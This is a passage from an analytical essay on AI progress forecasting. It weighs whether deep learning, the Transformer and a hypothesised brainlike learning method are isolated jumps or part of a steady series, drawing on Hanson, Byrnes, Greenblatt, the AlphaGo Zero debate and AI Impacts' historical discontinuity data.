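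James Somers had made a more tentative version of the argument a year earlier, in MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017). He reduced modern AI to deep learning, and deep learning to backpropagation, an idea from the 1980s. He suggested that people who thought they were at the start of a revolution might be at its end. If researchers had got most of the gains they could from backpropagation, progress might level off.

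His evidence was reasonable at the time. Image-captioning programs made absurd mistakes, such as describing a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. Hinton complained that most conference papers offered only minor variations on existing methods, and his own candidate for the next advance, a way of grouping units into "capsules", hadn't yet improved results much. At MIT, Joshua Tenenbaum hoped his group's work on more flexible, humanlike learning would follow the same path as backpropagation, but thought it might take another couple of decades.

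The plateau Somers feared didn't come. The Transformer, published three months before his article, led to large language models, chatbots and reasoning models. Yet his description of the field as resting on one old idea remains accurate, because all of these are deep networks trained with backpropagation. A forecaster who correctly counted only one fundamental idea in AI in 2017, and predicted a plateau for that reason, would have been badly wrong about the next nine years.

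### Hanson's small steps

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that large breakthroughs account for most progress. In March 2018 he argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that research on innovation generally finds most of the value in many small improvements, and that AI had so far followed the same pattern. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he added that a big insight usually needs many small ones to make it work, which smooths out progress. He gave the example of a graph of the best locomotives over time, on which the biggest jumps make up only a small part of total improvement.

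Karpathy's account of AlexNet fits this view, since he describes "tens of thousands of smaller eureka moments" rather than a single discovery. But small steps can still produce a sudden result. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of the first nuclear bomb, which took many improvements that each added nothing to the explosive yield on their own, until the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons in one test. Similarly, the contest scores jumped with AlexNet even though its components had developed gradually.

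Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually uneven. If a few AI advances matter far more than the rest, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. To compare fields, researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. A paper with 200 citations in a field that averages 20 scores 10, the same as a paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 5. Hanson cited an article in *Science* reporting that most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of these scores. He expected recent machine learning to have it too.

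Hanson proposed the test but didn't carry it out, and in the 2019 interview he relied on the general pattern across fields. Even if machine learning's citation curve had matched other fields', that would have supported his view only weakly, mainly because, as he acknowledged, citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose three advances multiply performance by 2, 3 and 4 in one field, and by 2, 3 and 100 in another. If citations depend only on rank, the two fields will have identical curves. Hanson thought it unlikely that citations work this way, but he also told AI Impacts that progress might be more uneven in some fields than in others in a way that citations don't show. If so, machine learning would pass the test however uneven its progress was.

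An abnormal curve would also be ambiguous, because papers attract citations partly by already having them. A few very high citation totals would not prove anything either, because the most cited paper in a large field usually stands further above the average than the most cited paper in a small one, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. The most cited paper of this century describes ResNet, a very deep image-recognition network from 2015, but machine learning is now a huge field. Dean reports that researchers posted more than 32 times as many machine learning papers online in 2018 as in 2009.

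Citations also leave out much of what made AlexNet possible, such as cheaper chips and paid labelling, and they can't measure methods that companies keep secret. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

In 2019 Hanson also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. AI has improved so quickly since then that this now looks much too long, but that doesn't refute his view of how innovation works, because a field can make small steps very quickly. Hanson said he would give more weight to two large advances in a row. He argued that a single exceptional result should change a forecaster's expectations no more than a single exceptional earthquake would.

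### Whether the later advances count separately

The main objection to the isolated-event view is that more large advances followed deep learning. The Transformer appeared five years after AlexNet, and reasoning models appeared twelve years after AlexNet. Defenders of the view can reply that both were built on deep learning, so they belong to the same event.

Brooks has treated the Transformer both as a breakthrough of its own and as part of deep learning. In January 2022 he named it as a candidate for his next big thing, but said that all the candidates so far seemed to be "derivatives of deep learning", and that if nothing better came along, he would probably have to give himself a bad grade. By 2024 he counted large language models as the successful outcome of his prediction, with the 2017 Transformer paper as the key publication, and he repeated this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January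 01*. Later in 2026, in *Four Time Scales*, he described everything from the 1943 neuron to language models as a single development that took sixty years of research. He wrote that once an idea works in the laboratory, a "gold rush phase" often follows, in which major tweaks to essentially the same idea arrive every six months or so.

The reply does succeed against anyone who treats AlexNet, the Transformer and reasoning models as three independent events. Breakthroughs that depend on one another tend to come in clusters, and a rate measured within a cluster overstates the long-run rate. Suppose a founding breakthrough comes every 30 years and leads to two more within the next 15. The rate during those 15 years is one every five years, but over the full 30 it is one every ten, because the second 15 years have none.

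But the reply doesn't show that deep learning was unique, because AlexNet was a derivative too. It had one more layer than LeCun's 1998 network and a thousand times as many weights. If building on earlier work disqualifies the Transformer, it also disqualifies AlexNet, and the isolated event must be dated to 1986 or even 1960. Anyone who counts AlexNet but not the Transformer needs another way to distinguish them, such as the size of the improvement.

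Progress accumulated over earlier decades can't fully explain the Transformer either. Deep learning's success in 2012 depended on a design that dated from the 1980s but needed better computers. The Transformer benefited from the same chips and training methods, but its design was new.

The dependence of one breakthrough on another also doesn't support Lee's expectation of few further discoveries. If one breakthrough provides the parts for the next, another large advance is more likely soon after a breakthrough than at other times. A forecaster who accepts Brooks's account of a gold rush, a period of frequent advances, should expect more of them while it lasts and doubt only that the pace will continue indefinitely.

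A prediction by Brooks could help separate the two ways of counting. He expects academic researchers to make small but influential attempts at networks that go well beyond the 1960 kind of artificial neuron, with several candidates but no clear winner by 2036. If he is right, any large advance in neural networks before then will still use the old kind of neuron. By the standard of *Four Time Scales*, it will be another tweak to the same idea, but anyone forecasting what AI systems can do would still have to include it.

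## The case for a sudden jump from a neglected idea

Alexander thinks the next large advance will probably resemble deep learning or build on it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, disagrees. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025, he argues that language models will never become AGI, and that someone will eventually reach AGI with a very different learning method that needs far less computing power. He guesses this is 5 to 25 years away. Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence within two years, and perhaps within the same week.

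### Why a better method might exist

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they run one general learning method. People have only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body, so he doubts that the method is very complicated. Yet the same brain design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of the cortex, but nobody has turned one into a program with much practical use. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

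He also thinks language models have a built-in limit because they learn mostly by imitating human text. Imitation gives them a lot of ability quickly, but he expects them to struggle beyond what people already know. His test for AGI is whether a system could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help.

The brain shows that such a method is possible, but not that it is simple or very different from deep learning. Some of Byrnes's readers think the cortex and the Transformer both build a general model for predicting the world, in which case the missing parts might be additions to a language model. One reader pointed out that several newer designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, and inferred that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these designs might share a limit because they share an approach. Both explanations fit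 the evidence, since none of those designs is very different from deep learning.

### How little computing it might need

Byrnes expects that a single gaming graphics chip could run an AI as capable and fast as a person, and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the roughly 2 × 10^25 used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He ignores current trends because he thinks each learning method has its own relationship between computing power and performance. His estimate depends on his view of which calculations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the essay.

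A commenter based another estimate on the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, Byrnes's smaller run would cost about $13,000.

The commenter offered this as a reason to expect a new method even if language models stall, because many research groups can now afford experiments on the scale of human learning. On its own, the argument didn't justify more than about a 25 percent chance of AGI within ten years. Another reader asked why one lifetime was the right comparison, since evolution had effectively processed far more data in producing the brain. If researchers have to repeat much of evolution's search, they will have to pay for far more computation than one lifetime's worth.

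### "Someone would already have found it"

AI companies have billions of dollars to spend and every reason to look for a better method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely improve suddenly in ways that were possible many years earlier, but he gives a few counterexamples: wheeled suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the torpedo bat of 2025 (a baseball bat thickest where the player tends to hit the ball) and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

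These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but no large research field was competing to improve suitcases. Nuclear chain reactions are closer to AI in importance, but physicists couldn't have produced one until they understood the nucleus. Byrnes replies that AI researchers may also lack some piece of understanding. That is possible, but the idea would then be undiscovered rather than neglected, and nobody can tell how close researchers are to discovering it.

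An answer that looks simple in hindsight can take a long time to find. In statistics, which he also cites, confusion about how to infer causes lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework.

Language models might find the better learning method. Byrnes doubts it, because he expects them to remain research aids, like search engines. Even if they made the discovery almost unaided, he isn't sure he would care, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But the possibility matters for forecasting, because steady improvement in language models could make the sudden jump come sooner.

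### How a good idea stays neglected

Researchers can also know about an idea for years without seriously trying it. In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, the pseudonymous writer gwern describes how this happened to neural networks. The essay is on an anonymously edited wiki, but it carries gwern's name and began as a draft for gwern's 2019 newsletter.

On a small computer with little data, researchers get the best results by building their own knowledge into a program. A general method that learns everything from examples does worse, so it gets little funding and few people work on it. Nobody then runs it on a machine large enough to show its strengths, and its poor results discourage others from trying it. Computing gets cheaper in the meantime, but this makes little difference until someone with a single graphics chip can try many versions and beat the specialists.

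gwern thinks impressive demonstrations could have run on supercomputers quite a few years before they appeared. But researchers could have found the right techniques only through many failed attempts on those same expensive machines. If they had known the techniques from the start, progress since the 1980s would have looked gradual. On this account, the jump came partly from the delay in trying the method.

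The Transformer shows how a small test can hide a large advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) draws on Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM, which grows with training compute. The last column of the table shows what remains if a crude first version loses nine tenths of the advantage.

| Training compute | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Gain of a clumsy first version |
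|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations | 6 | 0.6 |
| 10^17 operations | 28 | 2.8 |
| Scale of the first Transformer, 2017 (extrapolated) | 91 | 9.1 |

A researcher who tried the clumsy version at the smallest scale would conclude that the LSTM was better, even though the same version would easily outperform the LSTM at the largest scale.

Forethought therefore expects methods of this kind to become easier to notice as computing power grows. By 2026, even a very bad Transformer would have beaten the LSTM by a wide margin. Today's laboratories can test ideas on much larger machines than neural network researchers had in the 1980s, so a method that needs scale should be noticed sooner, provided someone tries it.

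Researchers may not try a neglected idea while language models keep improving. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, partly because excitement about language models drew attention away from everything else. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if a competing idea is better. A brainlike method could lose this way if it ran badly on graphics chips.

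gwern's explanation fits Byrnes's forecast badly, however. It accounts for the neglect of methods that need a lot of computing, whereas Byrnes expects one that needs very little. If one gaming chip is enough, cheap experiments should reveal the method's strength, as they eventually did for deep learning. The falling price of a lifetime's computation offers a partial answer, because experiments on that scale have only recently become affordable for small groups. Otherwise Byrnes has to rely on the missing piece of understanding.

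### How fast the jump would be

Byrnes thinks that after the new method's first impressive results, superintelligence would take no more than about 30 person-years of further research. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasts millions of person-years for the same stage.

He argues that the new method would learn from scratch and have to work out everything for itself, whereas a language model gets much of its ability by copying people. Anything that could stop such a system at the human level would probably have stopped it earlier, before it did anything that language models couldn't. He compares the system to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work.

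In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method of language models since 2018, apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself, have raised training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year. If researchers get close to a new method's limits that quickly, its successor wouldn't need decades of refinement either. The estimate excludes better data and the techniques that let models handle long texts, both of which he considers important. He also stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models and that the comparison is fairly weak evidence.

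Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued for a slower transition in a reply to the original essay. People usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. An early version of the new method might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, yet still beat existing systems at some tasks. Developers would run it in the largest data centers and combine it with language models, so its first gains would partly blend into the existing trend. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research.

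He also doubts that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. He writes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but that getting from that core to today's models took years of work.

Another commenter supported him by arguing that evolution improves brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's learning method might combine, say, twenty separate innovations. Researchers could find a few of them, build something expensive or only moderately capable, and then spend years finding the rest.

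Byrnes answered that an incomplete version might be useful to an animal even if language models can do everything it does. A reader added that people don't have to discover the parts in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed it from simpler engines that all worked.

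This dispute depends largely on whether partial versions can be combined with existing systems. Greenblatt thinks almost any learning method can make some use of human examples, which would help early versions and smooth their progress. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder a brainlike learner. He points out that a person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a language model trained on the remark becomes more likely to repeat it. But even if he is right about that kind of imitation, engineers could find other uses for human data.

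### Seven years from obscurity to AGI

In a separate exchange, Byrnes challenged an essayist who had called AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely. The essayist had written that even a newly discovered method would almost certainly need more than seven years to go from conception to a working AGI. Byrnes pointed to language models, which went from barely existing in 2018 to routine use by 2025. He didn't take this as proof that the next method would move as fast, but he asked what could justify putting the chance below 10 percent. His own starting point was about 50 percent.

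The author admitted relying on intuition but offered some examples of slower progress. Deep learning took about four decades to get from an early form of backpropagation to AlexNet. Yann LeCun, who published a plan for human-level AI in 2022, thought it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. Researchers with unusual ideas also struggle to get funding, so a paper containing the key insight might go undeveloped for years.

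Byrnes objected to counting time from a paper's publication. He thought the time that matters for preparation is what remains once people recognize that a method is heading for AGI, and he guessed that this would be zero to two years. The two sides were measuring different intervals. An idea can stay obscure for decades and then advance very quickly, as neural networks did, so past ideas that took a long time to succeed don't rule out a sudden final stage. But a fast final stage doesn't make it likely that an idea published this year will produce AGI within seven years.

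### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In the late 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated Robin Hanson about sudden gains in AI. Yudkowsky thought one system could "foom", meaning that it would rapidly pull far ahead of all others. Hanson thought this unlikely because strong AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts, which no single team could produce alone.

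DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 reopened the argument. Earlier versions of AlphaGo were trained on games by human experts and used separate networks to propose moves and judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used one network for both tasks and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Within three days it had surpassed the best human players.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, emphasized that AlphaGo got stronger after its designers discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go. A single laboratory built the new version, AlphaGo Zero, with a simpler design. Computer Go had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human ability in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed game well suited to self-play and that AlphaGo Zero had no general intelligence,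 but he thought progress even in a narrow field should have been slower if Hanson was right.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias with his earthquake comparison, arguing that one big event is weak evidence of how sizes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger.

For example, suppose one theory is that 5 percent of AI advances are large jumps, and another is that 20 percent are. Over forty advances, the chance of at least one large jump is 87 percent under the first theory and nearly 100 percent under the second. Someone who gave the theories equal odds, and then learned only that a large jump had occurred, should raise their probability for the second theory from 50 percent to about 53 percent. If the very next advance was also a large jump, they should raise it to about 82 percent, because each advance is four times as likely to be a large jump under the second theory.

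The comparison assumes that the forecaster has a reasonable idea of the distribution. AI researchers have far fewer major advances to learn from than seismologists have recorded earthquakes. One event can also count heavily against a theory that gave it almost no chance. But Hanson's theory allowed for occasional large steps, so AlphaGo Zero didn't refute it.

Hanson also argued that AlphaGo Zero was another simple tool that beats people at a narrow task, as sorting programs and linear regression had long done. The complexity of systems with broad abilities would be better evidence, and language models now offer some. They can do a very wide range of tasks with a basic design that is simpler than Hanson's view would suggest, which favors Yudkowsky. But a large industry needed years of work and enormous spending to bring them to their present level, and several companies have stayed close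 to the lead, as Hanson would have expected.

It is also unclear how sudden the progress in Go was. In a conversation on AGI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump, and asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even stand out on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. The day before AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, forecasters on one prediction site gave it a 65 percent chance of winning, although by then they knew it had beaten a weaker professional.

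Greenblatt used AlphaGo Zero's training record to question Byrnes's comparison. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one run, the program went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best, while its total computation less than tripled. Such fast progress within a single run can be misleading, and the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. He estimated that going from skilled amateur level to far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times the computation if developers chose the best network for each amount of computation. Earlier Go and chess programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability.

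### Why this isn't a steady series either

Byrnes forecasts one decisive discovery, not a rate of discoveries. He can't narrow its date to a window shorter than two decades, and he thinks earlier advances are little guide to its size. A method that matched GPT-4 with a thousandth of the training compute would have a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000. If he is right that language models can never do what the new method will do, no amount of compute would let them match it, so the gain would have no finite value and couldn't be the constant multiple in a steady series.

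The smooth trends of recent years are weak evidence against his view, because an undiscovered method would not have affected them. But a forecast of a jump with so little warning is also hard to test. Greenblatt points out that people who expected gradual progress predicted massive investment in AI before AGI, while those who expected a sudden jump made almost no prediction about it. The investment came, and Greenblatt thinks this should shift the odds about two to one towards gradual progress. Someone who began with even odds would then give the sudden jump about a one in three chance.

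Greenblatt gives only about a 3 percent chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 top AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. But he gives about a 10 percent chance to a sudden jump, before AI can fully automate AI research, worth at least two years of overall AI progress. He equates two years of progress with a roughly 400-fold increase in effective compute, so even on his more gradual view, one advance could be forty times as large as the tenfold steps of a steady series.

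## How often technologies jump, and whether deep learning did

Greenblatt's odds of a sudden jump in AI are a personal judgment, and one way to check them is to count how often other technologies have jumped. The most detailed count comes from AI Impacts, which looked for developments that delivered decades or centuries of progress at once. It found ten very large jumps, in fields as different as pyramid building and superconductors. By the same measure, AlexNet, which marked deep learning's arrival, falls well short of a very large jump.

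### The AI Impacts investigation

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora or from a bounty offer, and others from image searches for graphs with abrupt rises (AI Impacts, 2019). For the cases they pursued, the researchers chose specific measures, such as how much cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. They ended up with historical records for 38 trends in about 21 areas.

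They measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represented, minus the years since the previous record. In a short or noisy series, an ordinary result can look decades ahead of the trend, so they called a jump robust only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out from any plausible continuation of it.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports ten events that caused robust jumps of more than a century. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nonstop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a ceramic superconductor. Another 53 events caused smaller or less robust jumps. Five of those were robust but worth only 10 to 100 years,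 and the other 48 belonged to trends too unclear to judge. (Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, which hardly affects the percentages.)

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large robust jump. But the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, which would tend to inflate this share, so AI Impacts calls its result a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. The bound is loose partly because some records cover short periods, and the researchers may have missed jumps outside them.

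The 32 percent also refers to a trend's whole recorded history, which for the height of buildings is thousands of years. In an average trend, large robust jumps came at a rate of about 0.1 percent a year, or one per thousand years. Though rare, they accounted for about 14 percent of the trend's total progress.

### What caused the largest jumps

The transatlantic flight of 1919 came from two fairly steady trends. Ocean liners had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years. Aircraft were improving much more quickly, but that progress didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in a modified bomber, they traveled about four times as fast as the best liner. Their flight put the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean 351 years ahead of the previous trend. Grace points out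 that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, so with enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Neural networks also improved for years on small problems before they could compete on large ones.

Nuclear weapons used a physical process that nobody had used in a weapon before. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Physicists had only recently discovered fission, and by the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, on which the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum mass of material, so engineers couldn't start with a tiny bomb and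 gradually enlarge it.

Superconductors made a jump that surprised theorists. These materials carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. Their highest working temperature had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists took the leading theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at roughly that limit. The following year a related material worked at over 90 kelvin, a gain that would have taken 140 years at the earlier rate. The record then rose about fourteen times as fast as before.

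Faster progress often followed a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who has just seen a jump should expect rapid progress for a while, but not necessarily another such jump. Only two of the twelve trends with a large robust jump had more than one.

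A series of equal proportional improvements can also look like a series of shrinking jumps. In 1942 a German V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometers, about twice the height of the Paris Gun's shells, and AI Impacts counts this as 120 years of progress. Two years later another V-2 roughly doubled the height again, but that counted as only 11 years because the trend had become much steeper.

### AlexNet in years of progress

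In the ImageNet contest, a program could offer five labels for each picture and made an error only if none of them was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the winning error rates as 28.2 percent in 2010, 25.8 percent in 2011 and 16.4 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won.

The lowest error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011. AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points the next year, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate, so the jump put progress 2.9 years ahead. AI Impacts repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error and with its reciprocal.

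| Measure | Change, 2010–2011 | Change, 2011–2012 | Years of earlier progress | Jump, less the year that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Reciprocal of the error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

All three jumps fall short of the ten years needed for even a moderate discontinuity.

They also all depend on a single year of earlier progress, since the contest had run only twice before. A slightly different winning result in 2011 would have changed the answer a great deal.

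| Best error in 2011 | Jump on the error rate | Jump on the logarithm | Jump on the reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.0% | 7.8 years | 10.5 years | 14.2 years |
| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 24.6% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |

If one result moves by 1.2 points in either direction, the estimate can be anything from about one year to fourteen. The organizers also changed the object categories between 2010 and 2011, and again before 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the size of the test stayed the same, but a small difference in difficulty could account for much of a 2.4-point change.

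The 2012 runner-up, which used older methods, adds to the doubt because its error rate was 26.2 percent, slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner. If the error rate of those methods fell only from 28.2 to 26.2 percent in two years, or one point a year, AlexNet was almost ten years ahead of them. AI Impacts calls the shape of the trend before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous", and we can safely conclude only that AlexNet was probably years ahead of that trend, not centuries.

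An advance with a small figure can still have had a large effect on its field, because the calculation measures only how abrupt the advance was. For example, AI Impacts found no break in the trend of American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. Deaths began falling fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and the drug's main advantage over its predecessor may have been that it was far less unpleasant to take.

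AlexNet's effect is easier to see in the years that followed. Most entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all did in 2014. The winning error fell by 36 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won, then by 29 percent in 2013, 43 percent in 2014 and 47 percent in 2015, so two later winners made larger proportional gains than AlexNet. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error in 2017 as 2.25 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person, and the organizers then retired the task. The error fell by about a third each year from 2012 to 2017, compared with less than a tenth from 2010 to 2011. The comparison is weak here too because the earlier rate comes from a single year, but the results fit a lasting change of pace better than a single jump.

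### Speech recognition and object detection

Speech recognition has a much longer record. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested programs on Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, by measuring the percentage of words each program gets wrong. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, report that the error rate fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004, when the older statistical approach was at its height. With deep networks, several groups later reached 12 to 14 percent using much simpler systems, and IBM reached 8.0 percent in 2015.

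Speech recognition error fell by about 6 percent a year between 2000 and 2004, and by about 6 percent a year on average between 2004 and 2015. The figures come from separate evaluations, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that deep learning brought speech recognition back to its earlier trend after some slow years. Under AI Impacts' method, which subtracts slow years, the jump would be close to zero.

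Deep learning looks more impressive in a direct comparison. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reprints the results of an earlier experiment that compared a deep network with an older system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The older system had an error rate of 23.6 percent and the deep network 17.0 percent, a 28 percent reduction, equal to more than five years of progress at the earlier pace. Yet 17.0 percent was worse than IBM's result from 2004, so it wouldn't appear on a graph of records. New methods often start well ahead of a comparable old system but behind the most highly tuned one.

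In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, Hannun (2021) describes the 2010s as a decade of consistent improvement and credits faster graphics chips and better network designs, among other causes. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) report a best research result of 2.3 percent word error rate on Switchboard. However, they corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts and changed the scoring, so that figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

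The strongest case for a jump is object detection, in which a program finds the objects in a picture and draws a box around each. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) describe progress on the standard test as slow from 2010 to 2012. Their system, which used AlexNet's design to examine about 2,000 regions of each picture, scored 53.7 percent on the 2010 version of the test. The previous best was 40.4 percent, and an older system that examined the same kind of regions had scored 35.1 percent.

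The number of years of progress this jump represents depends on how fast the record had been rising. If it had been rising by two points a year and a year had passed, the jump equaled between five and six years of progress. At one point a year, it equaled about twelve. On ImageNet's own detection task, the winning score later nearly doubled, from 22.6 percent in 2013 to 43.9 percent in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues estimate that each addition to the training data added only about one to four points, and they attribute most of the gain to better methods.

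The same advance therefore produced a jump of three to six years in one task, possibly more than ten in another and roughly none in a third.

### A sample not chosen for jumps

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem, since the list's editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24 percent), including one of the doubtful cases, had "big" jumps.

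Sempere's figure is lower than AI Impacts' 32 percent, but it implies that large jumps are more common in technology as a whole, because Sempere hadn't looked for technologies that were likely to have them. The list may still overrepresent jumps slightly, since a technology with a dramatic moment in its past is more likely to get its own history page.

Sempere's definition was also looser than that of AI Impacts, which needed a series of numbers, because Sempere wanted to include jumps that nobody had measured. Sempere lists printing as a big jump, but AI Impacts found the record of book prices before Gutenberg too uncertain to call the later fall in prices robust. Sempere also counts radar, which improved very quickly during the Second World War because governments spent heavily on it. A single entry can cover a whole field, such as aviation, which Sempere includes because of the Wright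 brothers. AI Impacts examined airspeed records and found only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year one in 1956.

Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8 percent. A researcher from AI Impacts checked this guess against the seven of Sempere's likely big jumps that the project had also studied. Three of the seven had passed, which would raise the estimate to about five out of 50. The researcher suspected that the rate for a single technology was lower still, because a broad entry such as robotics contains many technologies, any of which could have jumped. Sempere then compared broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24 percent of each, though with so few cases the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

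To get a yearly rate, Sempere left out printing and measured how long the other big jumps took to happen, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1 percent a year. This applies only to technologies that eventually jump. If about one in ten does, the chance for a technology picked at random is about 0.1 percent a year. AI Impacts' yearly figure is also about 0.1 percent, but the match is partly a coincidence, because its trends were more likely to contain jumps and many of its records go back much further.

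### Choosing the metric

Almost any advance is a jump on some measure. The first transatlantic telegraph cable sped up the delivery of a 140-character message by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar.

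A skeptic can use the same freedom to find a measure on which progress was smooth. Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes this complaint to Yudkowsky, who thinks progress often looks gradual only in hindsight, once people know what to plot. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Tripling from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but tripling from 66 to 200 changes society completely. Readers of Sempere's essay made a similar point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It seemed to follow the existing trend in predicting text, but it could still have been a jump in some practical skill that nobody was tracking.

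Paul Christiano replies that the chance of a jump depends on whether people are already trying to improve the thing being measured. If a trivial change could make a company's product ten times better, the company would probably have made it already, so the qualities that customers pay for tend to improve smoothly. A quality that nobody is working on can jump as soon as someone starts trying to improve it.

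AI Impacts' data fit this reply fairly well. Sixteen of its trends tracked features other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, and averaged two large jumps each. Six tracked how well a product did its main job, and none had a large jump. But six trends are very few, and the researchers sorted the trends by their own judgment. People also cared how fast they could cross the Atlantic, yet crossing speeds account for four of the ten largest robust jumps. Strong demand doesn't prevent a jump when a new technology has to pass some threshold, such as a plane's range, before it can compete.

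The best protection is to choose a measure before an advance arrives and use it for every later advance. The ImageNet error rate does well by this standard. The organizers were already using it before AlexNet, and when they tried two other ways of scoring errors, the entries ranked in the same order. But the error rate measures only one skill, and the choice between the raw error, its logarithm and its reciprocal came after AlexNet.

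### How unevenly algorithms improve

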